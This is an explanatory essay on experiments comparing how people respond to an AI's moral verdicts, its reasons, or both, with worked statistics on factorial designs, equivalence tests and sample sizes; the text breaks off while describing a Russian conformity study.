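# Reasons Without Verdicts, Verdicts Without Reasons: Testing Whether People Who Agree with an AI's Moral Judgment Are Persuaded or Deferring

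## What do reasons-only and verdict-only conditions separate?

Reasons-only and verdict-only conditions are two arms of an experiment on moral advice. Psychologists have found that AI chatbots' answers to moral questions shift people's judgments. A person may weigh the chatbot's considerations and change her mind, or she may simply adopt its conclusion. To find out which, researchers can show one group of participants only the considerations (the reasons-only condition) and another group only the conclusion (the verdict-only condition), then compare the two groups' resulting judgments.

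For example, suppose someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. Should the seller keep the promise or take the better price? Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave this dilemma to participants in the UK. It comes from a scale of everyday moral conflicts that Singer and colleagues published in 2019. Participants can understand it without special knowledge, and they can't look up the answer.

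Landes and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each side. The advice in favour of the uncle was about trust, integrity and the satisfaction of keeping one's word, while the advice in favour of the internet sale was mostly about money. With the internet-sale advice, one person in each of the four conditions would read roughly the following after the description of the case.

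| Condition | What the person reads |
|---|---|
| No advice | Nothing further. |
| Reasons only | The internet price is a fair market price that the seller did not know about when making the promise. The extra $100 could go towards a course or a newer machine. The uncle will probably understand. |
| Verdict only | The AI's recommendation is to sell the laptop on the internet for $300. |
| Combined | The AI's recommendation is to sell the laptop on the internet for $300, followed by the considerations about the market price, the extra $100 and the uncle. |

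Anyone who reads only those considerations can make a decent guess at which way the AI leaned, which is a practical problem for the reasons-only condition. Landes and colleagues compared the verdict-only and combined conditions and found no evidence that the reasons made the advice more persuasive. They had no reasons-only group.

### Weighing and deferring

A verdict is the AI's conclusion about what is right or what should be done, in this case that the seller should take the $300. Reasons are the considerations offered for or against a verdict, excluding the fact that the AI reached it. In ordinary speech, "the chatbot recommended it" is also a reason, and people who defer to someone they trust treat that person's word as a reason to believe what they say. But if the definition included such reasons, giving a verdict would also give a reason, and the two conditions could not separate them.

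A reason in this sense can be terrible. For one comparison group, Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o support the internet sale by writing that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

Evaluating reasons means using one's own knowledge and sense of what matters to judge how far they support a conclusion. Deference is giving weight to a verdict because of who or what reached it, not because of one's own assessment of the reasons. Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a physicist and a friend. When a physicist teaches that matter has more than four phases, most listeners believe it without verifying anything, because the physicist seems to know. When a friend calls a particular bike a terrible idea, that may carry little weight, since the friend is no authority on anyone else's taste in bikes. But if the friend adds that the buyer's ride to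 work is five flat, paved miles and that this is a full-suspension mountain bike, the buyer can see the mistake for herself, and would see it just as well if a stranger had pointed it out.

The philosopher Robert Howell distinguished deference from persuasion by what sustains a belief. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), he imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app answers questions about routes. He defined deference as involving both forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of some other act of believing it. Someone who asks for advice and then sees the point of the answer is therefore not deferring. The advice prompted her belief, but her own grasp of the reason now sustains it.

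This is awkward for the experiment, because a participant in the verdict-only condition can agree with the AI without deferring to it. Suppose she reads the bare recommendation to sell on the internet, is surprised by it, and starts to think. She realizes that the uncle has not paid anything yet and could easily find another laptop, and she agrees with the AI on those grounds. The AI gave her no reasons, but by Howell's standard she has not deferred, since she supplied the grounds herself. Moral understanding, according to Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013), includes the ability to draw the right conclusion from the reasons and the ability to give the right explanation when one has only the conclusion. A reasons-only condition calls on the first ability. A verdict-only condition does not require the second, but it does not prevent participants from using it. Hills calls a moral claim that comes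 without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony", and she describes trusting it as letting someone else's judgment both form and sustain one's own. The experimenter can give participants pure moral testimony but cannot ensure that they trust it in this way.

Trust in the source can affect answers in the reasons-only condition too, even though it contains no verdict, because reasons usually contain claims of fact. One consideration in the laptop case is that the uncle will probably understand, but GPT-4o has no personal knowledge of him. A participant who accepts this prediction on the AI's word, and then decides for herself that an understanding uncle makes the broken promise tolerable, has weighed the moral question but deferred on a factual one. Howell calls this empirical moral deference and finds it much less troubling than pure moral deference, much as nobody minds trusting a scientist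 about which animals can suffer.

Howell also describes a priest who acts as a "moral calculator". The person asking already holds the relevant values and relies on the priest to work out which of them should prevail. This may describe the laptop case better than an AI imparting new moral truths does. Most people already know that promises matter and that $100 is worth having, but they may not have a settled view of how the two compare. A bare verdict gives them that comparison, while a bare list of considerations leaves them to make it themselves.

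### Doing both at once

Some philosophers use "deference" only for cases where another's testimony completely overrides one's own reasons and evidence, while Landes and colleagues use it whenever someone gives the testimony considerable weight. On the broader usage, which is more useful for experiments, deference can be partial, meaning that a person gives the verdict some weight because of its source, in addition to whatever weight they give the reasons on their merits.

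Imagine a participant who starts out fairly sure that the laptop should go to the uncle. She reads the combined advice. The point about the extra $100 strikes her as fair and brings her close to undecided, and the AI's recommendation of the internet sale then leads her to favor it. Neither the argument nor the recommendation would have been enough alone. She both reasoned and deferred, so the sensible question is how much of the change came from each. No single answer from her can settle that, but a comparison between groups can begin to, because some people in the other groups are much like her and read only the reasons or only the recommendation.

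### Why agreement is ambiguous

Suppose that a hundred people read the combined advice and sixty of them say that the seller should take the $300. Some of the sixty would have said so anyway. Others found the argument about money convincing, or took the recommendation and skimmed the rest. A few may give the answer without believing it. Howell distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action, as when he wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks best. A participant can likewise move a slider to match the advice without forming a view about whether the advice is right. We can't tell from the count of sixty how many people belong to each group.

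Asking people how they reached their judgment is of limited help in telling whether they were persuaded or deferring. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants who saw good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink, but their judgments moved no further than those of participants who saw only a recommendation.

This is why the study uses separate groups. The no-advice group shows how many people favour the internet sale without prompting. If the people who read only the reasons favour it about as often as those who read the combined advice, the reasons were enough to produce the agreement, and we need not assume that anyone relied on the recommendation. If they answer like the no-advice group, and only the people who saw the recommendation have moved, deference is a plausible explanation. It is not the only one, because people who saw the recommendation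 may have thought up their own reasons for it, as the woman did.

### The missing answer key

The same ambiguity exists in arithmetic, where it does far less harm. Suppose the seller asks the AI for 15 percent of $300, to work out a website's fee, and the AI gives $45. Someone could copy this down without understanding percentages. But anyone with a calculator can check the answer, so nobody would judge whether it is correct by counting how many people agree with it. And if the AI has got a thousand such sums right, people have some reason to trust it on the next one.

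A calculator cannot check whether the seller may break the promise. Howell describes the resulting difficulty as a problem about track records. To establish that a moral adviser has been right in the past, a person must already be able to detect the relevant moral truths. So it seems that the person either cannot establish that the adviser is reliable or does not need the adviser.

Howell himself thinks this dilemma is weaker than it looks. A person might be a good judge of one range of moral questions, check the adviser there, and then rely on the adviser outside that range. People also trust others to tell them who is reliable, as they constantly do with scientists. At the frontier of a science, only a handful of specialists can judge one another's record, yet outsiders defer to them without embarrassment. Hills notes that there are no accredited or universally recognised moral experts,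 but adds that an adviser only needs to be right about the matter at hand.

These replies are fair, and they make the contrast with arithmetic a matter of degree, but they help only a little in the laptop case. An AI would presumably pass a test on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is acceptable to torture people for fun. It is unclear how much that shows about its ability to weigh a promise against $100, because the laptop question is hard in a way that the torture question is not. There are also no outside specialists whose word might settle the matter, or at least the specialists disagree.

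Without an answer key, whether widespread agreement with an AI's verdict on a dilemma supports that verdict depends on how people came to agree. A hundred people who copied the verdict add no support for it, while a hundred who weighed the reasons and reached the same verdict could at least have reached a different one. This is true even if moral deference is not wrong in itself, which philosophers dispute.

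### Message content and source cues

The social psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) drew a similar distinction in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* between a central route to persuasion, in which people think carefully about the merits of the information in a message, and a peripheral route, in which a simple cue such as the source's expertise changes their minds without that scrutiny. The amount of thought varies continuously between these extremes. Evaluating an AI's reasons corresponds roughly to the central route, and agreeing because an AI reached the verdict corresponds to relying on a source cue.

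The correspondence breaks down because a reason can itself work as a cue. Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments as a peripheral cue. A participant may see that the AI has written four fluent sentences about market value and conclude that its advice must be sound without following any of them. Landes and colleagues take this possibility seriously when interpreting their own results. Deference can also take effort. Someone who reasons at length about whether a speaker is credible is still on the peripheral route, because she is thinking about the source rather than the issue.

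Some psychologists doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, treat cues and arguments as two kinds of evidence that people handle by the same process. In their example, Dr. Smith, an environmental specialist, argues that household use of freon destroys the ozone layer and ought to be prohibited. One listener accepts this conclusion because she believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be prohibited. Another has no such belief but accepts it because he believes that experts are right and that Dr. Smith is an expert. Both reason from a premise to the same conclusion. If Kruglanski and Thompson are correct, deferring and weighing reasons may feel much alike and take equal effort. But the two listeners still rely on different premises, and the reasons-only and verdict-only conditions need no greater difference than that.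 If Dr. Smith turned out to be a fraud with no knowledge of the environment, but the claim about freon still stood up, only the second listener would have to reconsider.

Do people who see only an AI's reasons for a moral verdict reach the same verdict? If they do not, but people who see the verdict do, does it follow that the second group deferred, that the reasons were poor, that the verdict was wrong, or something weaker?

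## How is such a study built and scored?

To answer these questions, researchers need all four conditions from the laptop case: no advice, reasons only, verdict only and combined. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one condition. Some people would sell the laptop online no matter what the AI wrote, and some would never break a promise to an uncle. Random assignment spreads both kinds of people roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, what they read caused the difference.

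Medical researchers call this a 2×2 factorial design. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a trial in which patients at risk of bowel growths received an omega-3 fatty acid, aspirin, both or neither. In the laptop study, the AI's reasons and its verdict take the place of the two drugs.

### Setting up the conditions

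Random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable if researchers then drop different sorts of people from different groups. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five. They then asked participants who had advised them and what the advice was, and left out anyone who got either question wrong. This rule would not work with all four conditions, because the reasons-only and no-advice groups have no verdict to report. Applying it only to the other two groups would mean comparing careful readers with everybody. Researchers can instead ask every group a question about the case itself, such as how much the uncle offered, before giving any advice.

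The texts also differ in length, since a bare recommendation takes one sentence and the same recommendation with reasons takes about five. If the longer text persuades more people, its length alone may have impressed them. Landes and colleagues therefore followed the bare recommendation with a wordy restatement of the dilemma, while Krügel and colleagues simply cut the sentences that contained the argument. Filler seems better, but it is hard to write neutrally. The restatement of the laptop case calls the $300 internet offer a "new opportunity" and never mentions a "promise", which could nudge a few readers towards accepting the offer. The no-advice group needs filler too, and it can't come from the AI, so the simplest arrangement is for the survey itself to present the filler as a summary of the case in every group that needs it.

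If people who read the AI's advice favour the internet sale more often than people who read none, the cause may be that any extra text about the laptop makes people think about money, whichever side the AI takes. Reversed conditions check for this by presenting the opposite verdict (sell to the uncle for $200), or the reasons for it, from the same source. If people are responding to the advice, they should now move towards the uncle. Both directions can use the same no-advice group, because if 40 percent of people favour the internet unaided, the other 60 percent favour the uncle. A full design therefore has seven groups, three for each verdict and one with no advice.

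Getting opposite advice from one AI is easy. GPT-4o wrote arguments for both sides of the laptop case on request, and Krügel and colleagues used real answers from December 2022, when ChatGPT gave opposite recommendations to differently worded versions of the same question. The two directions may not have equal effects, though. In one study by Landes and colleagues, judgments changed by an average of 22 points on a 100-point scale after advice to act selfishly, but by only 15 after advice to act generously. A study that tested only the selfish advice would have overstated the general influence of the AI's advice.

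Participants can either make a two-way choice, as in the bridge experiment, here between the uncle and the internet, or move a slider between them. Landes and colleagues scored their slider from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the generous one. Among participants who read the recommendation with good reasons or with none, the average fell from 25 to 17 after the AI recommended the selfish option. The average was still on the generous side, and a two-way choice would have missed everyone who became less sure without switching. But the 8-point drop is hard to interpret, because everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved most of the way across.

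The formulas below assume a two-way choice, which makes it clear who agrees with the AI. With a slider, researchers can count the people on the AI's side of the midpoint or use average scores instead of percentages.

Researchers must also decide whether to ask for a judgment only after the advice, or before it as well. Landes and colleagues did both in their later studies. They hid the dilemma among five others in the first round, then had participants chat with the AI before seeing the dilemma again. The earlier answer gives each person a starting point, so lasting differences between people no longer add noise to the results. Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2022), in *How many participants do i need to test an interaction?*, found in simulations that a mixed design, which compares groups but also measures each person more than once, raised statistical power by 75 percent without extra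 participants. But people who have already answered may not want to change their answer. Krügel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who received advice on an estimate stuck too closely to their own first figure. Researchers can check for this by letting a random half of each group skip the first question.

### Five comparisons and two invented examples

Let A be the percentage of a group that endorses the AI's verdict. A(N) is that percentage in the no-advice group, A(R) in the reasons-only group, A(V) in the verdict-only group and A(RV) in the combined group. If the AI sides with the uncle, A is the percentage of people who side with the uncle.

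The table applies five comparisons to two invented sets of results. In the "weak reasons" example, the percentages for N, R, V and RV are 40, 45, 62 and 64. In the "strong reasons" example, they are 40, 60, 60 and 62.

| Comparison | Formula | Weak reasons (invented) | Strong reasons (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of reasons alone | A(R) − A(N) | 45 − 40 = 5 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Effect of the verdict alone | A(V) − A(N) | 62 − 40 = 22 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
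| What reasons add to a verdict | A(RV) − A(V) | 64 − 62 = 2 | 62 − 60 = 2 |
| What a verdict adds to reasons | A(RV) − A(R) | 64 − 45 = 19 | 62 − 60 = 2 |
| Interaction | A(RV) − A(R) − A(V) + A(N) | 64 − 45 − 62 + 40 = −3 | 62 − 60 − 60 + 40 = −18 |

The interaction is the effect of reasons when people also see the verdict minus their effect when shown alone. With strong reasons, that is 2 points minus 20 points, or −18. An interaction of zero would mean that reasons add the same number of points whether or not people see the verdict.

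In both examples, the reasons add 2 points to a verdict. If the researchers had left out the reasons-only group, they would have 40, 62 and 64 percent in one example and 40, 60 and 62 percent in the other. They would probably conclude in both cases that the verdict moved people by about 20 points and the reasons hardly mattered. That would be badly wrong for the strong reasons, which moved people by 20 points without a verdict. Those reasons may add so little to the verdict because it has already moved the people they could persuade.

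A study without a reasons-only condition can show only that reasons add little once people have the verdict, not that reasons have no effect on their own. This limits what we can conclude from the experiments by Landes and colleagues and by Krügel and colleagues, neither of which had such a condition.

With an interaction as large as −18, researchers have to be careful about pooling groups. Comparing everyone who saw the reasons with everyone who did not, which Kahan and colleagues call an analysis "at the margins", uses all the participants at once. For the strong reasons, it gives averages of 61 and 50 percent, a difference of 11 points. But this figure averages two very different effects, 20 points in one situation and 2 in the other. Kahan and colleagues warn that when treatments interact, pooling gives a biased estimate of what one treatment does alone. Researchers can instead compare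 single groups "inside the table", as the five formulas do, but each comparison then includes fewer people.

Researchers should also report the interaction in percentage points. Many would analyse yes-or-no answers with logistic regression, which works in log-odds, and the statistics blog Data Colada points out that an interaction can be positive in log-odds but negative in percentage points. For example, a rise from 90 to 97 percent is larger in log-odds than a rise from 50 to 60 percent, but smaller in percentage points.

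### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Suppose the weak-reasons results came from 200 people per group. The difference between 62 and 64 percent would not be statistically significant, but the researchers could not conclude from this that reasons made no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, would run from about −7 to 11 points, so the reasons might have won over another tenth of the participants or put off nearly as many.

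This mistake is common. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of the psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result wrongly described it as showing that there was no effect.

A related mistake is to infer an interaction without testing it. Researchers might find that reasons alone raise agreement significantly but that adding them to a verdict does not, and conclude that the verdict makes the reasons redundant. Data Colada lists this mistake among the explanations for why so many interaction studies seem to have worked. Two effects can hardly differ even though one falls just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it, so the researchers have to test the interaction itself.

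No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero. Equivalence testing asks instead whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The researchers choose a margin before they collect the data, say 5 points in either direction. Then they run two one-sided tests. They suppose that the reasons raise agreement by 5 points or more, and check whether the data contradict this. They also suppose that the reasons lower agreement by 5 points or more, and check that. If the data contradict both suppositions, the two conditions are equivalent within the margin. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain, this comes to the same thing as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90 percent because each test accepts a 5 percent risk of error, one at either end.)

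With 200 people per group, the 90 percent interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −6 to 10 points, and the result is inconclusive. With 1,700 per group, it runs from about −1 to just under 5, and the researchers can report equivalence. With 10,000 per group, the difference would be statistically significant and the conditions would still be equivalent, because the researchers would have measured a real but negligible effect very precisely. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, distinguishes these three outcomes from a fourth, in which the difference is significant and the researchers cannot rule out that it is large enough to matter.

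The researchers have to fix the margin in advance because anyone who has already seen an interval that ends at 10 points can decide that 11 points is negligible. They also need a reason for choosing it. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force. Acidity would have to rise by about 0.3 pH units to explain this, so researchers who want to rule out acidity could set a strict margin of 0.1. The same reasoning applies to the laptop example. If the verdict moves people by 20 points and the question is whether reasons add much to that, then 5 points, a quarter of the verdict's effect, is a defensible margin. Someone who thinks that even 3 points would matter should say so before the study starts and recruit the extra participants that a smaller margin requires.

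### How many people it takes

The approximate numbers below assume that about half of each group agrees with the AI, the rate at which yes-or-no answers vary most. They also assume 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect being tested if it exists.

| Aim | Calculation | People per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point difference between two conditions | (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 50 × 50 / 10² | about 390 |
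| Detect a 10-point interaction | (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 50 × 50 / 10² | about 780 |
| Establish that two conditions are equivalent within 5 points | (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 50 × 50 / 5² | about 1,700 |

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The 50 × 50 represents the variability of the answers. It is counted once for each group in the calculation, whether two or four, because each group adds random error. For equivalence, 1.645 is the value for a one-sided test, and 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the two tests share the 20 percent chance of failure. The equivalence formula appears in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of online tools for clinical trials. Lakens gives 1,713 per group for a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, which equals the same 5 points when yes-or-no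 answers are evenly split.

Detecting an interaction takes twice as many people per condition as detecting a simple difference of the same size. It also requires all four conditions rather than two, so the total rises from 780 people to more than 3,100. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. Offsetting that takes four times as many people, or sixteen times as many if the interaction is also half as large as the main effect.

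The size of the interaction depends on how much of the reasons' effect the verdict cancels. Data Colada calculates that a study needs twice as many people per group as one testing the reasons alone if the verdict cancels the effect completely, and four times as many if it cancels only 70 percent. Detecting the −18 interaction in the strong-reasons example would take about 230 people per condition, while detecting the −3 interaction in the weak-reasons example would take more than 8,000. In practice, a study with a single dilemma and an ordinary research budget won't detect a small interaction.

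Even 1,700 per condition may be too few to establish equivalence, because the calculation assumes that the true difference is zero. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power*, a statistics course page, calls this assumption optimistic. If the true difference were 2 points, as in both invented examples, a study of that size would establish equivalence only a little more than half the time, and restoring 80 percent power would take about 3,200 per condition.

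A study with a wider margin needs fewer participants, but its result may be meaningless. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 people per condition, that margin is about 0.41 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Researchers could then conclude that the reasons had a negligible effect even if those reasons swayed a fifth of the participants.

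### One person, three judgments

These percentages show only the net effect of giving reasons. In the weak-reasons example, 62 percent agree when they see the bare verdict and 64 percent agree when they also see the reasons. The reasons may have won over two people in every hundred and changed no one else's answer. Or they may have won over twelve and put off ten, who would have accepted a bare recommendation but found the remark about the understanding uncle glib. The group percentages would be the same in both cases.

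The matching 60 percent figures in the strong-reasons example are ambiguous in the same way. Reasons alone and the verdict alone each lead 20 more people per hundred to agree with the AI. These may be the same sort of people, who agree given any encouragement, or one sort may respond to reasons and another to verdicts. If they were different sorts, and each still responded when shown both, agreement in the combined group should reach about 80 percent. It reaches only 62, which suggests that they are mostly the same sort. But seeing both could also cancel the effect for some people, perhaps because those who would have trusted the verdict alone read the reasons and trust it less.

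Adding participants would not settle this, because each one answers under only one condition. In a staged design, each participant judges the laptop case unaided, again after reading the AI's reasons, and a third time after learning its verdict. The researchers can then see who changes their answer at which step. Someone who sides with the uncle at first, and with the internet after both later steps, changed her answer when she read the reasons. Someone who sides with the uncle twice and then switches changed hers only when she saw the verdict. A few people may agree with the AI at first, disagree after reading its reasons, and agree again after learning its verdict, and group totals would not show these changes.

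The staged design also needs fewer people. By Lakens's method, about 860 people who answer twice give the same statistical power as 3,400 split into two groups, provided that the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5.

However, it has no verdict-only stage, so it can't measure the effect of the verdict alone or the interaction. Researchers can partly fix this by showing a random half of participants the verdict first and the reasons afterwards. This would also identify the ten people per hundred who accept a bare recommendation and then drop it when they see the argument.

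The bigger worry is that repeated questions change the answers. A participant who has twice said that the laptop should go to the uncle may stick to it to avoid looking fickle, and the verdict, which comes last, will then seem less influential than it is. Being asked the same thing three times can also push a participant to change her answer, because she may suspect that her first one was wrong or that the researcher wants to see a change. And some people change their answers to a hard question from one minute to the next without any new information.

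Researchers can measure how much people drift by asking another group the same question three times with only filler in between. They can also run the staged design alongside separate groups. By the last stage, the staged participants have seen everything the combined group has seen, so the two groups should agree with the AI about equally often. If 64 percent of the combined group agree but only 55 percent of the staged participants do, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, then the earlier questions probably made people less likely to agree.

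## Does adding reasons to an AI's moral verdict win more agreement?

Three experiments have compared people who saw only an AI's moral verdict with people who also saw its reasons. Adding reasons made no detectable difference to how far people came to agree with the AI in the two larger experiments, but made a considerable difference in the smallest. None had a reasons-only condition, so they show only what reasons add to a verdict.

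### The footbridge experiment

In a 2023 study of 767 people, Krügel and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT's advice could sway people on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. After ChatGPT advised pushing, 63 percent thought it was right, compared with 25 percent after ChatGPT advised against it. All of the advice came with an argument, so the argument might have been what persuaded people.

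The researchers ran a new experiment in May 2023 to check. Participants read one of ChatGPT's answers from the previous December, for or against pushing, either in full or with its several sentences of argument removed. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from an unnamed moral advisor. The eight groups had 1,269 people in total. The table shows what percentage of each group thought pushing was right.

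| Source and advice | With argument | Without argument | Change in agreement with the advice when the argument is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, push | 70 | 77 | −7 |
| ChatGPT, do not push | 27 | 23 | −4 |
| Moral advisor, push | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| Moral advisor, do not push | 18 | 19 | +1 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, and in three of them, agreement was lower when the advice included an argument. ChatGPT's advice to push went to 346 people. If about half of them read the argument, the 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly 9 points on either side of the 7-point drop, so the argument may have lowered agreement by as much as 16 points or raised it by as much as 2.

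Averaged over the four comparisons, agreement fell by about 3 points when the verdict came with arguments, with an interval from roughly −8 to 1. This would not establish equivalence within a margin of 5 points, because the arguments may have lowered agreement by more than that. If they raised it at all, the increase was probably small. These results apply only to a few sentences that ChatGPT produced in late 2022, and a current model would probably write a stronger case.

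The groups that ChatGPT advised to push and not to push ended up 43 points apart with the argument and 54 points apart without it, so the advice clearly mattered. But the study also had no group that received no advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from each kind of advice. Krügel and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which most people rejected pushing, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect.

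A bigger problem is that the researchers excluded anyone who, after judging the case, could not identify the advisor and the advice. They had announced this rule in advance, but it probably removed a larger share of the people who weren't persuaded and so made the advice look more influential than it was. Participants who followed the advice could work out what it was from their own answers, while those who ignored it may have forgotten it.

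The check could also have hidden an effect of the arguments. If reading several sentences of argument helps people remember which side the AI took, more unpersuaded people would have passed the check in the groups that read an argument. Those groups were larger, with 666 people against 603, although chance would produce a gap that big about one time in thirteen. If all 63 extra people were unpersuaded, removing them would raise agreement in the argument groups from about 75 to 83 percent, compared with 78 percent in the groups without an argument. That extreme case is unlikely, but the possibility of some such effect means the interval above is somewhat too narrow.

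### Good, missing and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues varied the advisor's identity, then its record, and finally its reasons, in three separate studies.

In the first study, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas, including the laptop case, after reading GPT-4o's advice on each. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from GPT-4o and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated Shields more reliable than the AI (58 against 51 out of 100), but they did not follow him more. Whichever advisor was named, people who read selfish advice gave judgments 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a 10-point difference in the two advisors' influence.

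In the second study, 490 participants asked their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. For some participants, it was instructed to give advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one person asked about teammates not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of this version at −33 and the good version at 38.

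Participants then read the same sensible advice from the first study, about either the laptop or a used car, presented as if AdviceAI had just written it. The advice was no less persuasive coming from the useless version. The changes after generous and selfish advice differed by about 24 points with the good version and about 29 points with the useless one. Given the confidence interval, a good record could have added at most about 5 points. People also quickly revised their opinion of the useless version, rating its quality at about zero after reading the sensible advice.

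In the third study, 663 people used only the good version, which always recommended the selfish option. One group read the recommendation with good reasons, another with a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, and a third with absurd reasons, such as claims that fortune-telling squirrels predict fame for the seller and that the seller's phone might start printing money.

In the groups given good reasons or no reasons, the average judgment fell from 25.3 to 16.9. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that good reasons were just as persuasive as none.

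Their numbers don't quite support that. The group without reasons moved by 6.94 points and the two groups averaged 8.4, so the group with good reasons must have moved by nearly 10. The reported test statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1 to 7 for this 3-point difference, so the reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation. This is weaker evidence against the value of reasons than the footbridge experiment provides.

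The absurd reasons had a much clearer effect. People who read them moved 6.93 points towards the generous option, which the AI had recommended against. They ended up about 14 points away from where the bare recommendation would have moved them. So at least some participants took the reasons into account, even though good ones made little difference.

### Why would people follow a bare verdict?

Krügel and colleagues think that people want to escape the dilemma. Choosing between two bad options is unpleasant, and any advice offers an easy way out, with or without an argument. People justify their choice to themselves afterwards. In the published version of the study, *Justification optional* (2026), they suggest only that advice might offer an easy escape.

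They base this partly on participants' ratings of the advice after judging the case, on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29), but they were no more likely to follow it. Among participants who followed advice that came with an argument, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated its plausibility at 4.31, while those who believed it came from a moral advisor rated the same text at 3.79. Yet participants saw ChatGPT as having less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues infer that people who follow a source without authority make up for this by telling themselves that its advice was sound.

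The higher ratings among ChatGPT's followers could also reflect who chose to follow the advice, an explanation the researchers dismiss too quickly. If people give a chatbot's advice less weight than a moral advisor's, they may follow the chatbot mostly when they find its advice convincing, but sometimes follow the moral advisor even when they don't. ChatGPT's followers would then give higher plausibility ratings without any rationalizing. The researchers argue that random assignment rules this out, but they randomized only which advice people received, not who followed it. ChatGPT did have slightly fewer followers when the advice included an argument. And among everyone who read the argument, including those who rejected the advice, the difference in plausibility was much smaller, at 3.95 against 3.76.

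The result with absurd reasons is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people will accept any reason that relieves their distress over a dilemma. If they only wanted relief, the reason about squirrels would have worked as well as any other. But the laptop case is much less distressing than the footbridge case, so people may have had little distress to relieve.

Landes and colleagues propose that people consider each of an AI's moral recommendations separately and defer to it if it seems good enough and nothing about it raises a red flag. They compare this to using code from a chatbot after checking that it isn't obviously broken, without working out whether it is right. This account fits the second study, where a useless record did not matter once the advice looked sensible. It also explains why absurd reasons did harm but missing reasons did not.

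This account is plausible, but the results have other explanations. For example, participants who saw only the verdict may have supplied their own reasons, since it is obvious why $300 is better than $200. If so, they were weighing reasons too, and the AI's reasons added little because participants already had most of them.

Participants who read the good reasons agreed more strongly that AdviceAI had raised new considerations than those who read only the recommendation. But the new considerations may have been the less important ones. The idea that the extra $100 could go towards education, for example, may be new to a participant without being much of a reason to break a promise.

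The restated dilemma makes the comparison harder to interpret. Besides its favourable wording about the internet offer, it repeats both prices, so the group without reasons saw the main financial reason again right after the recommendation. Landes and colleagues therefore compared a full argument to a recommendation plus a reminder of the facts that argument mostly relies on. A better test would use a case in which readers are unlikely to guess the reasons and the description doesn't reveal them.

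Landes and colleagues also did not ask any group the same question twice without advice, so some of the movement may be ordinary drift. Drift alone cannot explain why one group became more selfish and another more generous, but it could change the estimated size of each effect. If people without advice would have moved 3 points towards the selfish option, the bare recommendation accounts for only about 4 of its 7 points, and the absurd reasons had an effect of about 10 points rather than 7.

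Selfish advice with good reasons, from the good version of AdviceAI, moved people by about 18 points in the second study but only about 10 in the third. This difference also needs explaining, and it is larger than the one between good reasons and no reasons. The researchers had also picked the laptop and car dilemmas for these studies because advice had changed people's judgments about them in the first study. In that study, AI advice had a statistically significant effect on only three of the six dilemmas, so people do not follow advice on every dilemma, with or without reasons.

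Participants may have treated the absurd reasons as evidence about the dilemma as well as about the AI. If the best case for selling to a stranger was about squirrels, they may have inferred that there was no good case. Or they may have wanted to distance themselves from an AI that was clearly talking nonsense. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that the advice would backfire, and they recommend caution in interpreting this result.

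### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. Their experiment, with 165 participants in Russia, follows the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity studies from the 1950s. Asch had actors posing as participants all give the same wrong answer, and tested whether the one real participant would go along with them.

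Venerina and colleagues used 18 moral dilemmas, many of them variations on the runaway trolley. One group heard an AI's bare answer before giving their own. Another heard the answer with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm. A third group heard actors on a video call give their answers, and a control group answered alone. The AI was simulated by an assistant who played recordings of a synthetic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the AI or the actors gave answers that went against common moral opinion.

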